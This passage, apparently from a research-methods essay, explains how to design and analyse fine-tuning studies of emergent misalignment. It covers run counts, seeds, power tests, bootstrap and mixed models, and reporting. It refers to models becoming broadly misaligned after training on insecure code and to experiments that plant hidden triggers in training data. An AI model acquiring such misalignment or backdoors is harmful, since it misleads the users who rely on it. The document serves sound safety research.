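With 24 questions, one schedule seemed about 15 points safer than another that had learned less. With 320 questions, the difference nearly disappeared. Each question had 100 answers, so sampling noise was small, and the early differences came mostly from how particular runs behaved on particular questions. Choosing the largest difference among many pairs also exaggerates chance variation, because it favors pairs that differ by luck. These results cover one model and one dataset, and the researchers don't rule out that some schedule could help.

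### Which factor to vary next

The questions and the judge are usually the first things to vary, because changing them requires no training. At the prices used earlier, having GPT-4o rescore 8,000 existing answers costs about $20. New questions also require generating new answers, which costs little for small models.

Adding seeds, datasets or base models requires new training runs, so with a fixed budget, more of one means fewer of the others. Schreiber and Goldstein's eleven models, with two seeds each, allow a comparison of seeds and base models. The standard deviation of the delta is about 1.2 points across base models, after removing the part due to seeds, and 0.53 points between seeds of one model. The base model thus contributes about five times as much variance as the seed. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, which had by far the largest effect, the variance ratio is still about 2.6.

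Suppose a researcher wants the average effect over base models like these. Let B be the variance between base models and R the variance between seeds. With L base models and J seeds per model, the variance of the average is B/L + R/(LJ). She has the resources for 22 deltas, each from one insecure and one secure run.

| Design | Standard error of the average delta |
|---|---|
| 1 base model, 22 seeds | 1.20 |
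| 11 base models, 2 seeds each | 0.38 |
| 22 base models, 1 seed each | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning another base model also uses a new seed, so it helps average out variation between models as well as between seeds, while another seed on an existing model helps only with seed variation. A second seed per model would be a better use of the budget only if setting up a new model cost more than about ten times as much as the pair of runs. This calculation treats the models as a random sample, which they aren't, and related models add less information than unrelated ones. The same reasoning applies to datasets, but nobody has trained on enough of them with repeated seeds to give a similar estimate.

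For a narrower claim, such as that medical advice does more damage than financial advice to one particular model, a researcher needs more seeds, and testing other base models can't replace them. A broad study also needs more than one seed per model if its individual cases are to be interpreted. With one run per model, a model that shows no effect may be resistant, or another seed might have produced the effect.

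Varying several factors at once gives the strongest evidence when the effect survives. If another team changes the dataset, base model, questions and judge and still finds broad misalignment, a quirk in any one of them can't be the whole explanation. But if the effect shrinks or disappears, the team can't tell which change was responsible. jfpio's first result had this problem because both the answers and the judge were new when the rate fell from 21.5% to 9.85%. Rescoring the same answers isolated the judge's effect without new training, though only for judges that were still available. Tracing a failure to the dataset or the base model requires changing each one back separately and training again.

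Varying one factor at a time makes failures easier to trace, but it leaves some combinations untested. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and finds a large misalignment effect. She switches to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the effect vanishes. She then fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3.1 on medical advice and finds misalignment again. She would conclude that the dataset hardly matters and that Llama is safe, without ever having trained Llama on the medical advice.

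## Designing and analysing a study that can afford few runs

A researcher who has chosen a recipe, a set of prompts and a judge still has to divide her budget between training runs and outputs. If a run costs c_run and a judged output costs c_out, then J runs with m outputs each cost J(c_run + m × c_out) in total. If every output answers a new prompt, the variance of the average score is (R + W/m)/J, where R is the variance between runs and W is the variance among the outputs of one run.

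### How many outputs per run

Multiplying the cost by the variance removes J and leaves

c_run × R + c_out × W + m × c_out × R + c_run × W/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of outputs per run is therefore

m = √(c_run/c_out × W/R) = √(c_run/c_out × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. If a run costs as much as 10,000 outputs and ρ is 0.016, as in the earlier example with a between-run standard deviation of 5 points, m is about 800. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another run.

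Suppose her budget equals the price of ten such runs. One run with 90,000 outputs gives a standard error of 5.0 points for the recipe's rate, five runs with 10,000 outputs each give 2.2, and nine runs with 800 outputs each give 1.7.

At the prices listed earlier, a Qwen3-8B run costs only as much as 250 judged outputs, so the best number of outputs to judge is about 125 per run. For GPT-4o it is about 690. A smaller ρ raises these numbers. If the between-run standard deviation is 1 point instead of 5, they become about 630 and 3,500.

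A researcher rarely knows ρ in advance, but a bad guess loses little precision. In the example with 800 outputs, using 200 or 3,200 instead raises the standard error by only about 7% for the same money. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a similarly flat optimum for the number of times to run a model on each coding problem. Using five repeats widened the interval by 1.3% when the best number was about 16, and by 9% when it was about 1.6.

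The formula comes from survey sampling and works for any two nested levels. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to research ideas that AI agents turn into programs, where researchers can either add another program or run another training seed of an existing one. A second seed per program was worthwhile only if a program took roughly 10 to 13 times the resources of a seed.

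The formula doesn't guarantee enough runs for an analysis. With a small budget, the best m may leave only one or two runs, and it is then better to sample fewer outputs from each model and train more models. If the study has only eight prompts, extra outputs also lose their value sooner, because they don't reduce the interaction between runs and prompts.

### How many runs per arm

Each run contributes one score to a comparison of recipes, so the power calculation counts runs. To detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level, each arm needs about

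2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation of the runs' scores. With σ = 5 points, this gives 4 runs per arm for a 10-point effect and 16 for a 5-point effect. These numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known, while a t-test has to estimate it from the same few runs. The t-test needs about 6 runs per arm for the 10-point effect and 17 for the 5-point effect.

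The next table also gives the smallest p-values that exact tests can produce. A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to choose which three runs get the first label. Even if every run in one arm beats every run in the other, the same split with the labels swapped is equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/20. With four runs per arm, there are 70 ways and the limit is 2/70.

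| Runs per arm | Effect a t-test detects 80% of the time, if σ = 5 points | Smallest two-sided permutation p | Smallest two-sided p with matched seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 15 points | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 12 points | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 10 points | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 9 points | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 6.6 points | below 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 17 | 5 points | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

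The last column is for studies that use the same seeds in both arms and analyse the differences within pairs. The exact test then flips the sign of each difference at random. With J pairs there are 2^J possible sign patterns, so six pairs are the minimum for p < 0.05.

Krishnamachari recommends a practical minimum of ten seeds. That is a reasonable default, although a study with ten seeds would still miss many 5-point effects if σ = 5.

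*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) is a guide to this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning, and *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) has a recent example. Reveron-Fonseca trained two small agents, one with memory and one without, to find a ball in a grid of rooms, using the same 30 seeds for each. Reveron-Fonseca then calculated from the measured variances that a comparison like this needs 3 seeds to detect a 20-point gap, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Evaluating every agent three times instead of once only reduces the 43 to 36, because most of the variation comes from training.

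The figure of 3 is too optimistic because the formula assumes σ is known. A t-test on three pairs would detect the 20-point gap less than 40% of the time, and she would need five pairs for 80% power.

Reveron-Fonseca also shows how much information a study loses by reducing each run to a pass or fail. The study counted an agent as having learned the task if its score passed a threshold at two consecutive checks. Replaying the same saved agents changed this result for 8 of 30. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful seeds would take 93 seeds. An alignment researcher who classifies each run as "misaligned" or "not misaligned" loses information in the same way, so she should analyse each run's misalignment rate instead.

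To claim that two recipes are equally safe, a researcher needs an equivalence test and a separate calculation of the number of runs. The test works like the stricter rule suggested earlier for safe checkpoints. The researcher sets a margin in advance, and the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within it. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) examined an earlier comparison by Knopov of two ways to train a detector. The methods' scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale where 1 is perfect, but each method had only two runs. With a margin of 0.01, that study had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Twelve runs per method would have raised the chance to 80%, assuming the methods were truly identical. With σ = 5 points and a margin of 5 points, the same calculation gives about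 18 runs per arm.

### Testing the runs' scores

The simplest analysis is a t-test on one score per run:

1. Average all the outputs of each run, so that a study with three runs per arm has six numbers.
2. Calculate the mean and the variance of the scores in each arm.
3. Divide each variance by the number of runs in that arm, add the results and take the square root. This is the standard error of the difference.
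4. Divide the difference between the means by this standard error and compare the result with a t distribution.

The test doesn't need a separate correction for sampling noise. Knopov and Shvai prove that if each run is scored on its own sample of test items, the variance between the observed scores estimates R plus the sampling variance. If all runs are scored on the same items, as they usually are, the test applies to the difference between the recipes on those items.

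When J is small, the t-test relies on a poor estimate of the spread, because it comes from only two or three runs. The t distribution allows for this if the scores are normally distributed, but not if the recipe occasionally produces a run that collapses and none of the observed runs did.

A permutation test doesn't assume normality, but once every run in one arm beats every run in the other, a wider gap doesn't lower the p-value. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two kinds of model with three seeds each, and every run of the new method beat every run of the old one. The difference in the share of problems solved was 4 to 5 points, while the original seed was within 0.15 points of the average of the two later ones. The exact p-value is still 0.10. A t-test would be clearly significant, and I think that is the more sensible answer, since nothing in the scores suggests that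 a fourth run would land 4 points away. But the extra confidence comes from assuming that the runs' scores have no long tail, and six runs are too few to check that.

### Resampling the runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. For nested data, it has to resample the runs first:

1. Draw J runs with replacement from the J runs in each arm, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
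2. Within each drawn run, draw its outputs with replacement. If the claim is about new prompts, draw one set of prompts for the whole study and use it for every run.
3. Calculate the difference between the arms.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Skipping the first step gives the narrow intervals that describe only the trained models.

With very few runs, even a bootstrap that correctly resamples runs gives an interval that is too narrow. Suppose one arm has three runs with so many outputs that sampling noise is negligible. The lowest run is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7%, and so is the highest. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the distribution is symmetric, all three runs will fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter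 of the time, so the interval contains the mean only 75% of the time. The same argument gives 50% for two runs. A normal approximation gives about 85% for five runs and 90% for ten.

*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) has only four seeds per setting, so it calculates all 256 possible resamples instead of drawing thousands at random. It uses the resulting intervals only to describe how well the four runs agree.

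Individual seeds can also give conflicting results when their average is stable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared methods of shrinking models, using five seeds in each of eight settings. In five settings, results from at least two seeds disagreed on which method was better. Yet in six of the eight, resampling reversed the ranking of the five-seed averages less than 5% of the time. The disagreement between seeds matters to a reader who plans to use a method once, while the stability of the average ranking matters more to someone choosing between recipes.

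Resampling runs became prominent in reinforcement learning, where training was expensive and published studies often had 3 to 10 runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical study would have found. Conclusions based on single summary scores were often unreliable, and some published rankings may have been wrong. Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap intervals, which were too narrow with three runs but good with about ten or more.

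Their result depends on having trained a separate agent for each game in each run. Ten runs therefore produced 260 agents, and the bootstrap could resample the runs of each game independently. In a fine-tuning study, each run produces one language model that answers all the prompts. Resampling runs independently for each prompt would treat that model's answers as if they came from separate models, and would leave most of the between-run variance out of the interval.

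They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of scores before averaging. It makes comparisons of typical performance more stable, but it would be a bad summary for many safety questions, because if one run in ten becomes badly misaligned, that run may be the most important result.

Later work such as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) turned these recommendations into broader guidance, and Reveron-Fonseca separated the sources of noise. For language research, *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) suggests using the observed scores to decide whether to do more runs. The researcher adds a constant improvement to a copy of her runs' scores, resamples both sets and counts how often a test detects the improvement. If it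 rarely does, she needs more runs. With three runs, this check relies on the same poor estimate of the spread.

### Mixed models

A mixed model analyses individual outputs but includes a separate deviation for each run. For misalignment, it assumes that

log-odds of a misaligned answer = arm average + run deviation + prompt deviation

The software estimates how much the run deviations vary and uses that estimate to calculate the uncertainty of the difference between arms. It can handle runs with different numbers of usable answers, and prompts that every run shares. But if researchers leave out the run deviation, even if they include one for prompts, the model treats outputs of one run as independent replicates of the recipe.

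With few runs, the estimated variance of the run deviations is often zero. A common estimate subtracts the variance expected from sampling noise from the observed variance between runs. If the runs differ less than sampling noise alone would predict, the result is negative and is set to zero. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which studies methods for improving AI agents through repeated revision, used at least eight runs per configuration and still got a negative estimate for 9 of 117 configurations.

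The estimate of between-run variance is more likely to be zero or negative in smaller studies. Suppose the between-run standard deviation σ is 5 points, the misalignment rate is 20% and each run has 100 outputs. The estimate will then be zero or negative about 18% of the time with three runs per arm, and about 32% of the time with two. If the software sets the variance to zero in these cases, the analysis becomes the pseudoreplicated test it was meant to replace. With three runs per arm, sampling 800 outputs per run reduces the chance from 18% to about 1%.

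A Bayesian model avoids estimating the spread between runs as exactly zero by starting from a range of plausible values. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) analysed 72 language models, three for each of 24 conditions, and assumed beforehand that the run deviations had a standard deviation between zero and about 1 on the log-odds scale, with smaller values more likely. At a 20% misalignment rate, a deviation of 0.5 on this scale is about 8 percentage points. 72 runs can provide enough data to outweigh a bad assumption, but with only six, the assumption would largely determine the width of the interval. A researcher with so few runs should repeat the analysis with a larger assumed spread and report whether her conclusion changes.

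### Borrowing the variance from other experiments

The reanalysis of twelve models pooled the spread between seeds because two runs per model give so little information about it. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) did something similar with small language models trained in 16 configurations. Fifteen configurations had two runs each, and one had five. Each pair adds one degree of freedom and the set of five adds four, for a total of 19. If all 16 configurations have the same variance, the pooled runs estimate it as precisely as 20 runs of a single configuration would.

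Partial pooling relaxes that condition by giving some weight to the study's own runs. If earlier experiments suggest a standard deviation s₀ and the new study measures s with d degrees of freedom, the combined variance is

(d₀ × s₀² + d × s²) / (d₀ + d)

where d₀ is how many degrees of freedom the researcher thinks the earlier evidence is worth. It should be small if past experiments had very different spreads. The test then uses d₀ + d degrees of freedom.

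Suppose the earlier evidence suggests a spread of 5 points between runs and is worth 8 degrees of freedom, and the new study has three runs per arm, which gives d = 4. If the new runs vary by only 2 points, a difference must exceed 4.5 points to be significant in an ordinary t-test. Partial pooling raises that threshold to 7.5. If the new runs vary by 8 points, partial pooling lowers the threshold from 18 points to 11. If the true spread were known to be 5, the threshold would be 8, so borrowing helps in both cases by moving the threshold closer to that value.

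Borrowing a variance estimate from other runs is unsafe when the new runs differ in something that affects the spread. Han's Korean models varied 18 times as much in one arm as in another, although the prompts and the base model were the same. Smaller models are also a risky source, since the true accuracy of Jordan's BERT-large runs varied ten times as much as that of the BERT-base runs. A control arm whose misalignment rate is always 0% can't provide the variance for a treated arm, because its rate has no room to vary. The spread in training loss is a poor guide to the spread in answers to questions far from the training data.

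Borrowing too small a σ makes false positives more likely. If a researcher relies entirely on a borrowed σ and the true one is twice as large, a test at the nominal 5% level will find an effect about 33% of the time when there is none. She should check how large σ would have to be to overturn her result, as in the earlier analysis of single-run studies, and say whether comparable experiments have shown a σ that large.

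### Cheaper ways to get replicates

Using the same seeds in both arms helps if a seed that produces a high score in one arm tends to do so in the other. But a paired test has half as many degrees of freedom as an unpaired one. With three runs per arm, matching seeds narrows a typical confidence interval only if the scores correlate at more than about 0.58. With ten, a correlation of 0.14 is enough.

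Matching seems to have had almost no benefit in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment. The two agents' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the gap between unmatched runs would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The reported interval implies about the same for matched runs. Those agents had different architectures, and matching may help more when both arms fine-tune the same model with the same initial adapter. Matching is worth doing because it requires no extra training, but a power calculation shouldn't assume an unmeasured benefit.

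*Pilots on small models.* At the prices given earlier, training Qwen3-8B twenty times and judging 125 outputs per run costs about $20. This would narrow that model's σ to between about 25% below and 50% above the measured value. It would also probably show at least one collapse if the recipe collapses in one run out of five. I see little reason to skip a pilot at that price, but its results are only a rough guide to how a larger model will behave.

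Pilots on the real model will usually be smaller, and a small pilot often underestimates σ. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance made the main study much less likely to be too small. For instance, if five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 80% upper limit is 6.2, and planning with 6.2 instead of 4 multiplies the required number of runs by 2.4.

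*Shared releases.* When a group publishes the weights from all its runs, others can study the variation between runs without training anything. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) first analysed how parts of a small language model learn to handle ambiguous words, then checked the findings on nine published versions of Pythia-14M trained with different seeds. Knopov and Shvai tested their method on 25 published versions of BERT and a collection of up to a thousand image classifiers. Alignment researchers could support similar work by publishing the adapter from every run instead of a single example. But ten papers that use the same nine models have only nine independent runs in total, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

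An independent rerun by a second team can check for coding errors as well as lucky seeds, especially if the team trains several models itself. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports such a rerun for subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait by training on that model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The rerun used five seeds per condition, three base models and about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed. The project took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, or less than half an hour per combination. However, all five seeds in a condition shared one generated dataset, so the uncertainty intervals don't cover variation between datasets.

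### Many experiments inside one run

Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every question. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, proposed doing many experiments in a single training run. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and included ten experiments, which together changed only 1.8% of the data. One added descriptions of fictional things to see how often the model needed to read a fact before learning it. Others planted a hidden trigger or leaked benchmark answers. Five of the ten repeated published experiments, and all five reached the same broad conclusions as the originals.

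The method requires experiments that don't interfere with one another. Each experiment's outcome must have the same probability distribution whether it is the only experiment in the run or shares the run with any combination of the others. If this holds, comparing the modified model with an ordinary one gives each experiment's effect separately.

Testing every combination would require the many training runs that the design is meant to avoid, so Bordt and Pawelczyk check for interference with less compute. They take a partly trained model, continue training it briefly on the data from one experiment, and measure the outcomes of all ten. They repeat this for each experiment to build a table of which experiments affect which outcomes, and they also try all ten together. They found no significant interference between their experiments, although the check wasn't suitable for one of the ten. The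 check did detect interference where they expected it, when training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. A brief test can still miss interactions that only develop over a long run.

Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments in one training run if they change much of the data or target similar behaviours. This rules out the approach for most comparisons of emergent misalignment datasets. If one run includes both insecure code and bad medical advice, and the model becomes broadly misaligned, nobody can tell which dataset caused it.

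Even when the experiments are independent, the method gives each one only a single run, and all ten results come from the same seed. A single run can supply real replicates only if the researcher assigns the treatment to separate items inside it. Suppose she plants 1,000 artificial strings in the training data, randomly choosing which appear once and which 16 times, then tests how well the model memorised each. If no string affects how well the model memorises another, the string is the experimental unit, and the study has 1,000 units for a claim about that run. Broad misalignment is a property of the whole model, so it can't be assigned item by item.

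### What to report

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites an audit of 85 language-processing papers in which more than half used seeds in a risky way and 24 used one fixed seed. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that incentives are partly to blame, because extra detail gives reviewers more to criticise and rarely helps a paper get accepted. The most useful details take only a few lines:

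- *The number of runs in each arm*, including failed and discarded ones. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) states that its unit of replication is a training run and lists how many it has for each condition, including those with only one.
- *What the seed varied.* The subliminal learning rerun explains that its seed set the initial adapter weights and the order of the examples, but not the dataset. Readers also need to know whether the arms used the same seeds, and which stages of training were repeated.
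- *Every run's score*, with the number of outputs behind it. Readers can then spot a collapse, apply a different test or pool the variance with that of other studies. Agarwal and colleagues published all their individual runs for this reason.
- *What the error bars cover.* A caption should say whether they are standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals, and whether they include variation between runs, prompts and outputs. If an arm has one run, "95% interval over prompts for a single trained model" is enough.
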